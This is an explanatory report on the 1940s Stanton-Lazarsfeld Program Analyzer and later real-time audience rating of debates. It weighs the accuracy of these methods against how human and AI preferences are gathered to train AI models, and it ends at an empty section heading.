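# The red and green button test of the 1940s as a model for moment-by-moment human feedback on AI outputs

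## What was the red and green button test, and why compare it with the rating of AI outputs?

American radio researchers devised the red and green button test in the late 1930s as a method of audience research. A small group of listeners sat in a studio and heard a recorded program. Each listener pressed a green button when they heard something they liked, a red one when they heard something they disliked, and neither when they were indifferent. A machine called the Program Analyzer recorded when each press occurred during the program. Afterwards, an interviewer went back over the program with the group and asked the reasons for their reactions.

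Developers of AI systems similarly want to know what people think of the text their systems write. They gather these judgements in very large numbers and use them to train the systems further. This report compares the two methods because a judgement of AI text usually covers a whole response, while a button press in the studio applied to a particular moment of the program.

### The studio visit of November 1941

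The sociologist Robert Merton came across the test by accident, as he recounts in *Introducció a la segona edició de The Focused Interview* (2011), the Catalan translation of a 1987 essay. In November 1941 he and his wife were invited to dinner by Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian social researcher who worked with him at Columbia University and directed the Office of Radio Research. When they arrived, Lazarsfeld told them that the Office of Facts and Figures, a federal information agency, had just telephoned to ask for tests of how audiences reacted to radio programs intended to raise morale. Lazarsfeld thought Merton should watch a test.

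After dinner Merton and Lazarsfeld went to the studio, the first Merton had ever entered. A dozen or perhaps twenty people (Merton was no longer sure) sat in two or three rows with buttons at their seats. The room had no one-way mirror, so the visitors stood discreetly at the side. When the program ended, one of Lazarsfeld's assistants questioned the listeners about their reactions, and Merton began passing Lazarsfeld notes about faults in the questioning. Afterwards Lazarsfeld asked for his opinion, and Merton explained his criticisms in more detail. Lazarsfeld said another group was due soon and asked Merton to show them how to do the interview. Merton also agreed to analyze the interviews already done, and a report reached the agency within a week.

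### Who invented what

The machine and the test were both in use before Merton arrived, and his own essay names the device after Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton. Merton's contribution was to criticize the interview and then rebuild it over the following years. He often gets credit for the whole procedure, but his essay doesn't support that.

Dividing the credit between the other two is harder. Stanton was a psychologist who directed research at the broadcaster CBS and later became its president. In Columbia University Libraries' *Frank Stanton* (2006), an oral history, he dates the idea to 1937 or 1938, when he wanted a way to judge programs before they aired. One Saturday, while a few colleagues were discussing techniques, Lazarsfeld picked up a loose-leaf desk calendar and proposed that listeners turn a page at every click of a metronome and mark the page whenever something displeased them.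 Lazarsfeld had done much the same in Vienna, in research on popular music. Stanton thought the method was far too much to ask of people who were also supposed to be listening.

Stanton already had most of a better solution from his doctorate at Ohio State University, for which he had built toaster-sized recorders and installed them in people's homes to log whether the radio was on or off. *Radio Reception and Theories of Society* (Schmidt, 2006), a graduate seminar paper that draws on archives, traces their design to the polygraph's pen and moving paper strip. The Program Analyzer used the same arrangement, with buttons in place of the radio's switch. Stanton later told the Columbia University Libraries interviewer that he had been "generous in sharing the label", since the machine had nothing in common with Lazarsfeld's proposal "except that it did keep a time line".

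That is Stanton's recollection from many years later, and the exception is a large one. By his account, Lazarsfeld contributed the idea of tying each reaction to a moment, which distinguishes the method from asking people at the end whether they enjoyed themselves. It seems fairest to credit Lazarsfeld with the principle and Stanton with the machine. Contemporaries credited both. Time's *Radio*, a magazine report on the device's first findings, reports that the pair started work soon after they got together in 1937. The order of their names depended on who was speaking, and Schmidt notes that CBS called it the Stanton-Lazarsfeld analyzer.

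### From the network to the army

CBS made the most use of the machine. Stanton recalled in the Columbia University Libraries interview that his department had a program-testing section, which played programs to mixed groups of people. He believed that Lazarsfeld's office had no machine and borrowed the one at CBS. Writers and producers hated the tests, he said, because they did not want anybody judging their work, while management was delighted that it might know a hit in advance. According to Schmidt, the advertising agency McCann-Erickson paid a regular royalty from 1943 for "exclusive" use of the device, although nobody could patent it and others used it too.

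The method then moved to television. Stanton told Columbia University Libraries that CBS opened a West Coast branch and took the equipment on the road to see whether tastes differed by region. Time's *Television Panic Buttons* describes how the network's Program Analyzer Unit screened programs on both coasts with the same green and red buttons. Meanwhile, a competitor, Audience Surveys Inc., invited passers-by in Los Angeles to a free evening of previews and handed them a dial that turned from "very dull" to "very good".

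The analyzer was less successful in education. In *Radio Research 1942–1943*, Lazarsfeld introduced an article on its use with educational films, and researchers later tried a slightly more complicated version as a classroom aid. Schmidt reports that they tested several meanings for the two buttons, including "understand" versus "don't understand" and "important" versus "unimportant", but only "I am getting what I want" versus "I am not getting what I want" gave consistent results. Schmidt concludes that the device suited the networks but disappointed teachers because it registered what an audience wanted and gave little help with any other goal. The same limit will matter for AI systems, whose developers also have goals beyond pleasing the user.

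During the war, researchers used the procedure with soldiers. The army's Research Branch was studying the *Why We Fight* films, a series that the Hollywood director Frank Capra made to explain the war to American troops. The psychologist Carl Hovland contracted Lazarsfeld's office to assess audience reactions, and Merton directed the work. The office tested four of the films: *Prelude to War*, *The Nazis Strike*, *Divide and Conquer* and *The Battle of Britain*. Capra believed that he was reaching the ordinary recruit, but Merton, quoted by Schmidt, said that "these kids didn't know what he was talking about". Merton developed the focused interview from these sessions and later work at Columbia. It is a method of questioning people about their reactions to a specific experience that the researcher has analyzed beforehand. His team soon used interviews without the machine, questioning a hundred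 New Yorkers in their homes in 1943 about a radio marathon for war bonds.

### How people rate AI responses now

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant. When a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming, developers can reward the system for getting it right. Explanations, poems and advice usually have no such check, so developers rely on people's preferences instead. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

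In the first step, the system writes two responses to the same request, and a rater, someone the developer engages to judge outputs under written instructions, decides which is better. Some developers collect the same choice from ordinary users by showing them two answers side by side. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on these methods, Lambert describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, which early versions of the chatbot Claude used, and a five-point scale with one. In practice almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on it.

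Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that putting two responses in order takes less effort than giving either an exact score, and that people do it more consistently. Ranking also yields more data, because a rater who ranks four responses supplies six pairs.

The second step is the reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives every response a single number, r, and the usual formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

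P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 percent, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The reward model can then score responses that no human has read.

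In the third step, the system writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Some developers use a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which trains on the same chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

AI models now do much of the judging. The online edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent. AI feedback spread because it was so much cheaper, and Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that it "became the default". Lambert knows of no study that has measured the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage,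 and some research favors having people judge the difficult cases and AI judge the rest.

A moment-by-moment record from human readers would probably cost more than a single verdict, so it would be worth collecting only where AI judges are a poor substitute for people. Two papers give examples. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges' preferences about long responses with references differed substantially from those of humans, in some cases because the judges relied on superficial features such as length or the year of a cited work. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that language models associate with an engaging answer against the engagement that real answers received on online platforms. The models' preferences were consistent with one another but did not reliably match the real engagement, and the models may have given too much weight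 to explicit logical presentation. Engagement is a doubtful measure of quality, so this second result shows only that the AI judges were a poor guide to what an audience would do, not that they were wrong about quality.

### One verdict for a long response

Suppose someone asks for help with a dispute over a rental deposit. Response A first explains the law clearly, then gives a wrong deadline and ends with an excellent draft letter. Response B gives the right deadline but is dull throughout. The rater chooses A. The reward model receives only the fact that A beat B, with no indication that the letter was the strength or the deadline the fault. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output the feedback refers to.

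Over many thousands of comparisons, a reward model can still learn that wrong deadlines lower a rating, because other responses will contain them without the excellent letter, provided that raters notice the errors. But learning this way is slow. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that because raters judge complete outputs, the reward arrives only at the end of a response, which makes training harder and increases the number of examples it needs. They regard this as a constraint of language, since people are unlikely to give feedback on unfinished sentences. The radio studio is a partial counterexample, because listeners there reacted to speech while it was still going on. However, a broadcast runs at its own pace, while a reader can skim, stop or go back.

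Stanton had much the same complaint about totals. In the Columbia University Libraries interview, he called the sum of a program's likes and dislikes a "crude rough composite measure". The main result was the points where listeners switched from liking to disliking, because a writer or producer could do something about those. Listeners who came in off the street often could not explain what they liked or disliked in general. But an interviewer with the tape and the script could tell a listener that they had changed their mind at one minute and thirteen seconds, and ask why. In Stanton's example, the answer might be that they didn't like the announcer.

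Ordinary preference collection has no equivalent of that exchange. Lambert lists alternatives to comparing whole responses, including having raters mark individual passages as good or bad or write a critique. He notes that these two methods give a richer signal but are harder to collect, and that developers seldom use them extensively.

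## How did the buttons produce a record, and how accurate was it?

Most of the evidence on the Program Analyzer's accuracy comes from people who worked with it. In their 1944 chapter *Listening to the Listener*, Hollonquist and Suchman explain how the machine worked and how to run a test, and then report their attempts to check the results.

### From the buttons to the tape

Listeners held a green button in one hand and a red one in the other. They kept the green button pressed for as long as they liked what they heard and the red one for as long as they disliked it, so the record showed when each reaction began and how long it lasted.

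Pressing a button pushed the listener's pen an eighth of an inch sideways on the moving paper, and the pen stayed there until the listener let go. A separate pen marked the seconds along the top edge of the tape, and another marked the minutes just below. Each listener had two lines below these, one for likes and one for dislikes. The machine could record only ten listeners at once, but because the program was a recording, researchers could play it to one group after another and add up the results.

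Hollonquist and Suchman advised hiding the machine and having listeners keep the buttons in their laps, so that nobody could see what the others pressed. They admitted that a studio was an artificial place to listen to the radio, but noted that listeners often began an explanation with "Well, if I were at home". They thought this suggested that people were judging as they would at home, though it could equally suggest that the listeners were aware of being somewhere else.

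### Running a test

Before any listeners arrived, the researchers determined what the producer, writer or sponsor wanted to know, such as whether the sound effects worked or how well listeners liked the commercials. They studied the broadcast and noted the passages that deserved attention. They also wrote the instructions and a questionnaire about the listeners' habits and backgrounds, and decided how many and what kind of people to invite.

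Staff began the session by demonstrating the buttons, reading out the instructions and running a short trial to make sure everyone could work them. Then they told the group to "just relax and listen" and started the recording.

When the program ended, the listeners filled in the questionnaire. For the interview, the tape was put up on the wall where everyone could see it, and a stenographer wrote down the answers.

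In the last stage, the researchers graphed the reactions, scored each part of the program, and sorted the interview comments by topic, often by cutting up the transcript and pasting all the remarks about one scene on a single sheet. Hollonquist and Suchman considered a test successful if it ended with a valid explanation for every major peak of liking or disliking. That is a weak check on accuracy, because people can usually find a reason for a peak that arose by chance.

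### Reading a program profile

Analysts drew a graph called the program profile. For each short interval, they counted the listeners pressing green and those pressing red, then plotted likes above a zero line and dislikes below it. The graph showed time along the top and scenes along the bottom.

One published profile shows how 49 schoolchildren responded to a comedy for teenagers. Its heroine, whom the chapter calls Ann, competes with her friend Harriet for a boy. At the start of the second scene, five minutes in, 25 of the children were pressing green, 8 were pressing red and 16 were pressing neither. Twenty-four seconds later, the count was 20 green, 14 red and 15 neither. The surplus of likes over dislikes had fallen from 35 percent of the group to 12 percent. Harriet giggles near the beginning of this scene, and the boys in particular disliked it as "childish". The likes then recovered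 and peaked at 7:35, as Ann explained her techniques for becoming popular.

The same profile includes a commercial in the middle of the program. The children tolerated the parts that were acted or sung, but during the plain sales talk from 14:06 to 14:30, dislikes peaked and likes fell steeply. A questionnaire about the whole program would probably have missed this difference. Hollonquist and Suchman found that respondents to such questionnaires remembered only a few elements of a show and gave too much weight to its end.

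A little later, at 15:20, the curve drops suddenly because, according to a footnote, the staff were changing the records. Anyone who read the graph without knowing this might have blamed the script.

Analysts could also draw separate profiles for different kinds of listener. In a test of a wartime drama about resistance in occupied Yugoslavia, 16 of the 59 listeners had close relatives in the armed forces. They reacted much like the other listeners for most of the first half. Then a narrator described the resistance army as clerks, doctors and plumbers, "people like you and me", and approval rose sharply among those with relatives in the forces but only moderately among the others. A single curve for all 59 listeners would have hidden this difference. The group of 16 was small, though, and Hollonquist and Suchman warned against generalizing from it without further tests.

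### Why three seconds?

The tape was accurate to one second, but tabulating every second for every listener was laborious. Hollonquist and Suchman therefore looked for the longest interval that would still show the details of a production. They settled on three seconds and counted an interval as liked or disliked if the listener had held the matching button for at least half of it. A profile drawn this way hardly differed from one drawn second by second, even at the breaks between items, where many people changed their reactions at once and a longer interval should have distorted the profile most. (The profile of the teenage comedy uses six-second steps only to make it easier to read.) Intervals of up to fifteen seconds still showed which parts of a program were popular, but they were too long for studying production details.

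An announcer's long-winded introduction of a war hero shows what the finer interval could reveal. When the announcer began, 20 listeners were pressing green. Nine seconds later, the hero was still unnamed and only 10 were. The number stayed low until the announcer gave the name, then jumped to 22. Fifteen-second intervals would have hidden most of the decline within a single reading. The researchers advised giving the name sooner.

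For most purposes, however, the researchers averaged over much longer stretches, such as a scene, a song or a commercial. They justified this by noting that, on a first hearing, more than two-thirds of reactions began in the first half of a program part and most ended in its last quarter. This pattern held most closely for music and least closely for drama. Nearly all the accuracy figures that follow concern these longer parts, so they don't show that the record was accurate to within three seconds.

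### One number for likes and dislikes

To compare scenes or whole programs, the researchers used a score that Lazarsfeld and W. S. Robinson had devised in 1940, which combines likes, dislikes and indifference into a single number. It runs from −3.19, if everyone dislikes everything, to +3.19, if everyone likes everything. In practice, scores stayed far from these limits. Listeners who called a program "very interesting" averaged only +1.28.

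A score of zero can mean that nobody pressed a button, or that as many people liked the material as disliked it. A dull scene needs livening up, but a divisive one may already please half the audience, so it needs a different remedy.

How often this matters depends on whether dislikes mirror likes, which Hollonquist and Suchman checked with correlations. A correlation measures how closely two sets of figures agree, from +1 for perfect agreement, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for exact opposites. If dislikes simply mirrored likes, ranking the parts of a program by each would give a correlation near −1. The results ranged from −.37 to +.47, depending on the program. In the programs with positive correlations, the parts that drew the most likes also tended to draw the most dislikes, a pattern that is visible in the profile but lost in the score.

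The researchers also tried using the buttons to record strong reactions. They asked 39 listeners to jiggle the button for an extreme like or dislike, while 40 others used the buttons in the ordinary way. The two groups ranked the parts of the program similarly, with a correlation of .76. But the jiggling confused people and interfered with their listening, so the researchers kept the simpler version.

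### Would another audience have produced the same profile?

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. The highest reliability figures that Hollonquist and Suchman report are split-half correlations of .99, .97 and .95 for three programs. In this method, the researcher divides the data from one test into two halves and checks how well they agree. Papastefanou (2013) explains in *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device* that the researcher can split either the people or the items they judged. Either way, both halves come from the same test, with the same recruiting and instructions, so high agreement shows that the record was not mostly noise but doesn't show that a new audience would have reacted in the same way.

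Playing the same program to separate groups is a harder test, and it produced lower figures. Four groups of 45 listeners, matched for personal characteristics, heard one program. The researchers ranked its parts by popularity in each group, and the correlations between the groups' rankings were between .60 and .80. Hollonquist and Suchman considered this fairly high, because many of the parts were similar and had almost identical scores, so a tiny difference could reverse their order. They added that the groups' reactions to an average second of the program differed by only 2 percent for likes and 3 percent for dislikes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two groups can press the buttons equally often over half an hour but at different places in the program.

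In further pairs of groups, the correlation was .91 for a variety show, with 40 listeners in each group, and .74 for a drama, with 35 in each. The variety show's correlation may have been higher because its separate items, such as a song and a comic dialogue, can differ greatly in appeal, whereas the scenes of a drama run into one another.

Hollonquist and Suchman also wanted to know how many listeners a test needed. They drew smaller groups from the 70 listeners who heard a drama and the 80 who heard a variety show, and correlated each smaller group's ranking with the full group's. The correlations rose with group size, and they concluded that fairly small samples were enough to judge the major sections of a program.

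The trouble is that the total contains the smaller group. With 65 of the 80 variety listeners, the researchers were largely comparing people with themselves. It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that everyone pressed at random, so that no part of the program was really more popular than any other. The average reactions of n listeners would still correlate with the average of all N, because n of the people are the same. The expected correlation is

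√(n / N)

For a group that makes up half of the total, this is .71. The table compares the published correlations with those that overlap alone would produce.

| Program | Listeners in smaller group | Published correlation with total | Expected from overlap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama (70 in total) | 10 | .68 | .38 |
| | 25 | .69 | .60 |
| | 35 | .79 | .71 |
| | 45 | .80 | .80 |
| | 60 | .87 | .93 |
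| Variety (80 in total) | 15 | .64 | .43 |
| | 25 | .90 | .56 |
| | 40 | .92 | .71 |
| | 55 | .92 | .83 |
| | 65 | .98 | .90 |

For the drama, the groups of 45 and 60 did no better than random pressing would have. The comparison is rough because rankings of a limited number of program parts vary a good deal by chance, but these rows provide no evidence that the profile was stable. The small groups are more informative. Twenty-five variety listeners reached .90, where overlap alone would give .56, so they must have largely agreed with the other 55. For the drama, the .74 between groups of 35 is the better guide because those groups had no members in common.

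So a few dozen listeners could identify the more and less popular sections of a program, more dependably for variety than for drama. Hollonquist and Suchman acknowledged that small samples were not enough to compare small items within a section. This makes the method hard to copy for AI responses, where a fault may take up one sentence and often only one rater reads the text. A developer could pool the marks from thousands of responses, much as training a reward model pools verdicts. That would show which kinds of passage people tend to dislike, but it would not make one rater's marks on one response more dependable.

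### Did the score measure what listeners thought?

An instrument can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what its users believe it measures. Hollonquist and Suchman looked for evidence of validity in programs that producers had revised after a test.

The main example is a wartime series that opened with a proclamation in German. The opening scored −.40, and as many as half of the listeners said they would have switched off at home. The producers replaced the German with English, and the opening scored +.57 in the next broadcast tested. Then they shortened the announcement and put Beethoven's "V-theme" before it, and the score rose to +.95.

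These are large changes, and American listeners plausibly preferred an opening they could understand, but the example is a weak test of the instrument. Nobody played the old opening to the new listeners for comparison, and each broadcast was a different episode. The researchers had picked out the opening because it scored badly, and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. The chapter is also inconsistent about the order of the changes. In an earlier passage, which the example cites, the V-theme was added first, while the German was still there. This inconsistency makes it impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

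Better record-keeping would not have solved a more basic problem, which is that researchers used the Program Analyzer both to recommend changes and to judge whether they had worked. If the buttons had measured something that mattered little to people at home, a producer who followed the advice would still have seen the scores go up. Hollonquist and Suchman proposed a longer series of tests as the "most valid measure", in which researchers would improve a program and try it on a new but similar group. That would have dealt with some of the doubts about the listeners, but researchers would still have been using the Program Analyzer to judge changes based on its own results.

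Another case does have an outside measure, the standard audience rating, which estimates how many people listen at home. A serial that mixed homely philosophy with old songs and hymns scored +.48 in each of two tests. Everybody liked the old songs. Religious listeners enjoyed the hymns, but others strongly objected to them. The producers cut the hymns to two, and a later program scored +.66. They also gradually made the characters younger. The serial's audience rating eventually more than doubled. This is the best evidence in the chapter that the advice was worth following. But Hollonquist and Suchman don't give the ratings or the dates, and they don't compare the serial with a similar program that didn't receive the advice. Several things changed over that period, so cutting the hymns may have contributed little to the increase.

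The remaining evidence compares button scores with the same people's written answers. Listeners who were "very interested" in a program averaged +1.28, the "interested" +.85, the "indifferent" +.67 and the "bored" −.07. People who said they would listen again averaged +1.21, and those who would have turned the program off averaged +.10. For a news program, regular listeners averaged +1.00 and others +.34.

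The order is right in every case, so the buttons clearly picked up something of what people thought. But two reports by the same person on the same occasion are likely to agree, and their agreement doesn't show whether the reactions were accurate at particular moments. People who called themselves indifferent had a clearly positive score, and even those who would have switched off scored slightly above zero, so zero was not a neutral point. A producer who took any positive score as a good sign would have been too optimistic. The scores were more useful for comparing one program or scene with another.

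One check covered the individual parts of a program. The researchers compared each listener's record with that listener's interview and redrew the curve to reflect what people had said. The new curve ranked the parts much as the old one had, with a correlation of .86. But the tape was on the wall during the interviews, so the listeners' explanations were not independent of the record they were used to check.

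### Later tests with televised debates

According to Papastefanou, CBS used the machine unchanged until the end of the 1960s. Social scientists have since adopted computerized versions, called real-time response measurement. In Germany, they have mainly used them to study televised election debates, with viewers rating the candidates during the debate using buttons, dials or sliders. These studies give a better idea of how accurate continuous rating is, partly because the researchers had no program to sell.

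Other early tests of the original method had also found high agreement within a single test. Papastefanou lists correlations of .89 and .93 from a study by Schwerin in 1940, and of .80 and .94 from a later one by Hollonquist and John Gray Peatman. Few studies have tested the same people twice. Boyd and Hughes did this in 1992, with a week between tests, and found an average correlation of .53. But they asked for feelings on the first viewing and for judgements of usefulness on the second, so the change of question may explain some of the disagreement.

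*Reliability and Validity of Real-Time Response Measurement* (Maier, Maurer and colleagues, 2007) compared two studies of the same 2002 German debate, one in which viewers used buttons and one in which they used dials. Papastefanou reports a correlation of .38 between the two second-by-second curves overall, and correlations between .46 and .69 for particular passages.

In *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages*, Maier (2013) treats the higher correlations at key points in the debate as a sign that both devices are reliable. Papastefanou, however, objects to calling such correlations large, because psychologists would ordinarily rate a questionnaire's consistency of around .60 as low to moderate.

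Both have a point. A button records nothing once the viewer stops pressing, while a dial stays where it is until the viewer moves it. The audiences were also different. And matching two curves second by second is much harder than ranking a program's scenes, so .38 is not directly comparable with the .60 to .80 of the 1940s. But finding out which sentence pleased or annoyed people requires second-by-second accuracy, and at that level the two studies agreed only loosely.

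Changing the device may not alter the results much. Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021), in *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen*, cite an experiment that randomly assigned people to a physical dial or an on-screen slider and found a correlation of .77 between the two. *Breaking Out of the Lab* compares viewers in a laboratory with others who used a smartphone app during the 2013 German debate. Waldvogel and colleagues put the agreement there lower, at just over .51, but the location and the people differed as well as the device.

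Their own study removes the difference in devices. In 2017, viewers of three regional debates rated the candidates over the internet, most of them presumably at home, using on-screen buttons that ran from a double plus to a double minus. The researchers split each audience at random into two halves, drew a curve for each half and correlated the two. They repeated this a thousand times so that the result would not depend on a single split. The typical correlation was .71 in North Rhine-Westphalia, .68 in Schleswig-Holstein and .32 in Lower Saxony, where the highest of the thousand correlations was .43. The researchers had set .60 as the minimum for acceptable reliability, which they admitted was arbitrary, and concluded that the curves as a whole had not met it.

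One likely reason is that the viewers in Lower Saxony pressed so rarely. They gave a rating every 38 seconds on average, compared with every 10 seconds in North Rhine-Westphalia and every 16 in Schleswig-Holstein. With about 87 people in each half, each half produced little more than two presses a second from which to draw the curve, compared with about thirteen in North Rhine-Westphalia. The researchers smoothed the curve over five seconds, which helps only a little. The viewers in Lower Saxony also had to rate the moderators, which may have made the task harder.

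Radio listeners in the 1940s held the button down for as long as a feeling lasted, so the tape showed how many people felt that way at each second, including those who had pressed earlier. The online buttons recorded only new presses, so they missed people whose earlier reaction was continuing. Asking readers of AI text to click now and then would have the same weakness, unless they could also mark how far their reaction extended.

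### Consistent people and unreliable curves

Some later studies report much higher reliability, but they measure something else. Papastefanou gave viewers a wristband with a red and a green button to use at home and divided one debate into minutes. He calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when the same people score high in every minute. It was above .90 for two debates, but some figures for a third fell below .70. Waldvogel and colleagues did the same with each candidate's turns of speech and found values above .90 in all three of their debates, including the one in Lower Saxony.

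A high alpha partly reflects the number of turns rated. Waldvogel and colleagues calculate that with 42 turns of speech, an average correlation of only .087 between turns produces an alpha of .80. They also warn that very consistent ratings may be a bad sign, because a debate changes constantly and someone whose reactions hardly vary may not be responding to what the candidates are saying.

Hollonquist and Suchman had already found that people differ in how they use the buttons. Some held one down throughout a program, others never pressed at all, and many made either short, frequent presses or long, rare ones. The number of presses a listener made in the first half of a program correlated with the number in the second half at .59 to .81. Such habits alone can produce a respectable alpha, regardless of the program's content.

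The same distinction applies to the later evidence on validity. Researchers usually test whether party supporters rate their own candidate higher, and whether viewers' ratings during the debate match their opinions afterwards of how each candidate did. Mostly they do, although Papastefanou points out that in the 2007 comparison the ratings clearly predicted viewers' choice of winner in only one of the two studies.

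A viewer who pressed green whenever their own candidate spoke would pass both tests and reveal nothing about individual moments. Waldvogel and colleagues partly ruled this out by accounting for viewers' opinions and expectations of the candidates before the debate. The live ratings still strongly predicted the later judgement of performance, with standardized coefficients between .74 and .87 (on roughly the same scale as a correlation). So the ratings did reflect something that happened during the debate. However, the viewers were volunteers, about seven in ten were men, and most were very interested in politics.

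For Lower Saxony, these coefficients were .86 and .84, among the highest of all, even though its curve was by far the least reliable. This is possible because averaging a viewer's presses over more than an hour gives a good idea of whom that viewer thought did well, whereas a few scattered presses in one second don't reliably show what the audience thought of a sentence. Readers' marks on the AI response about a rental deposit could likewise yield a trustworthy overall score without reliably showing whether the fault lay in the deadline or in the letter.

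Nevertheless, the method's main advantage over a questionnaire is that it records reactions to individual moments. During a debate in 2005, the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder declared his love for his wife, and many commentators and politicians were sure it had made a strong impression. According to Maier, the live ratings showed no particular response. A survey taken after the debate could not have shown this, because it would have measured the combined effect of everything the candidates said.

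Rating can interfere with the experience being rated. Maier describes experiments in which some students used buttons or dials to rate excerpts from a debate while others only watched. When the candidates calmly took turns, rating did not harm the students' memory of what they had heard. When the candidates quarrelled, the students who were rating remembered less, and it made no difference whether they used buttons or dials.

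## What does a press mean, and which moment does it refer to?

The tape showed when a listener had pressed a button, but not what the listener meant by the press or what in the program had prompted it. Hollonquist and Suchman ran experiments on both questions. Researchers who ask people to track emotion in recordings have since measured much more precisely how long people take to react to an event.

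### What were listeners judging?

Hollonquist and Suchman proposed that green generally meant wanting to "hear more" and red meant wanting to "turn off" the radio. They knew that this failed for melodrama. A listener absorbed in the story may hold down the red button whenever the villain speaks, and the more strongly they disapprove, the less they may want to switch off. When the story ends well, the same listener presses green. A producer who took the red peaks literally would cut the villain and lose the suspense.

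Button presses during a spoken AI answer could be misread in the same way. Someone who learns from a correct answer that they have missed a legal deadline may press red because the news is bad.

The researchers tried to use instructions to control what a press meant. Two fairly well-matched groups heard the same program twice. Both had the same instructions the first time. Before the second hearing, the researchers changed the instructions for one group only, so that the other group would show how much reactions changed because people already knew the program.

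In one experiment, Hollonquist and Suchman told listeners to react only to the content of a drama or only to its production, such as the music and sound effects. No single part of the program drew significantly different reactions under the two instructions. A difference appeared only when they combined all the musical passages, to which listeners judging production reacted 13 percent more than the control group. They concluded that the average listener can't separate what a program presents from how it presents it. Listeners may also have understood the instruction but forgotten it once the story began.

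Asking people whether they were interested, rather than whether they liked what they heard, made little difference either. Listeners judged music by whether they liked it, news by whether it interested them, and discussions largely by whether they agreed with the speaker, so a song and a political speech could get the same score for unrelated reasons. An AI answer can move from a factual claim to advice to a joke within half a minute, and these experiments suggest that telling people to judge only its accuracy might not be enough to keep them to one standard.

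Researchers who need a single, stable meaning now take much more care to get one. In *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026), four psychology graduates completed 30 hours of training before using a mouse wheel to track emotion in videos of therapy sessions. They rated each session first for valence (how negative or positive the emotion is) and then for arousal (how calm or excited it is). When a person's words conflicted with their face or tone of voice, the raters gave priority to the face and voice. They could also pause, go back and correct themselves, so their ratings are partly considered judgements. They were judging somebody else's emotion, and training can teach people what counts as sadness in a face, but a developer who trained listeners in what to like would no longer be finding out what they liked.

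### What did it mean to press nothing?

The number of likes for a part of a program was a poor guide to the number of dislikes, as the earlier correlations of −.37 to +.47 showed. Hollonquist and Suchman attributed this to the listeners who pressed neither button. The researchers had called this indifference, but pressing neither button turned out to mean different things to different people.

The researchers ranked the parts of a program by likes, by dislikes and by the number of people pressing neither button, separately for regular listeners to that type of program and for non-listeners. Likes and no-presses had a correlation of −.98 among regular listeners, and dislikes and no-presses had a correlation of −.96 among non-listeners. The researchers inferred that fans showed dislike by releasing the green button, while people who disliked the program as a whole showed approval by releasing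 the red one. One listener said, "I just took my finger off the red button when I liked it." No more than 32 percent of the group used both buttons in any test.

The two very high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. At any moment, the likes, dislikes and no-presses must add up to the number of people in the room. If fans hardly ever press red, nearly every lost like becomes a no-press, and the correlation will be close to −1 whatever fans mean by not pressing. The other two correlations are better evidence. Among regular listeners, dislikes and no-presses rose together (+.79), so the parts that made some fans let go of green made others press red. Among non-listeners, likes and no-presses rose together, though less closely (+.45). The inference is therefore fairly safe for fans and weaker for everyone else.

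This is a problem for the score that combined likes and dislikes, because it counted a no-press as zero for everybody. AI feedback would have the same problem. If a user marks only the faults in an answer, the unmarked sentences are probably acceptable, but if a user marks only what they enjoy, the unmarked sentences may include some that annoyed them. A developer would have to know each person's habits to interpret an unmarked sentence.

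According to *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (2015), dials with 9 or even 100 points later replaced the buttons and gave neutral views their own setting, in the middle. But viewers can forget to turn a dial back, and then an old opinion looks like a current one. Papastefanou reports that Maier and Faas preferred buttons partly for this reason.

When a listener presses neither button, the record also doesn't show whether they were torn or bored. *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (2026) deals with mixed feelings by having annotators mark "mixed" stretches of a recorded group discussion separately from their ratings on a scale from −2 to +2.

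### Personal habits and finer scales

Listeners tended to be consistent in how long they held a button down, as well as in how often they pressed it. For a variety show, the average duration of a listener's likes in one half of the show had a correlation of +.87 with the average in the other half. The correlation for dislikes was +.56. For a drama, the correlations were +.51 for likes and +.45 for dislikes.

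These habits affect the program profile. Someone who holds the green button for a minute is counted in twenty of its three-second intervals, while someone who presses for three seconds may be counted in only one, even if the second person was more enthusiastic.

Pressing habits also differed between social groups. In one drama test, educated listeners registered on average five more likes and seven more dislikes than less educated listeners. Their likes were 16 seconds shorter and their dislikes 7 seconds longer. Hollonquist and Suchman thought that the educated listeners might be more discriminating, or that this play might have appealed to them less. The tape did not show which explanation was right, and a producer comparing two audiences might have mistaken a difference in pressing style for a difference in taste.

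A finer scale might have separated strong reactions from weak ones. Listeners who jiggled the button for extreme reactions produced somewhat fewer no-presses than those who pressed it normally. Hollonquist and Suchman had no doubt that graded reactions were desirable, but the jiggling disturbed people's listening, so they decided it was more important to keep the task as easy as listening at home. Baggaley likewise argues in *Continual Response Measurement* that the validity of data from computerized methods depends on how complicated the task is and how well people can cope with it.

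### Reactions to what comes next and what came before

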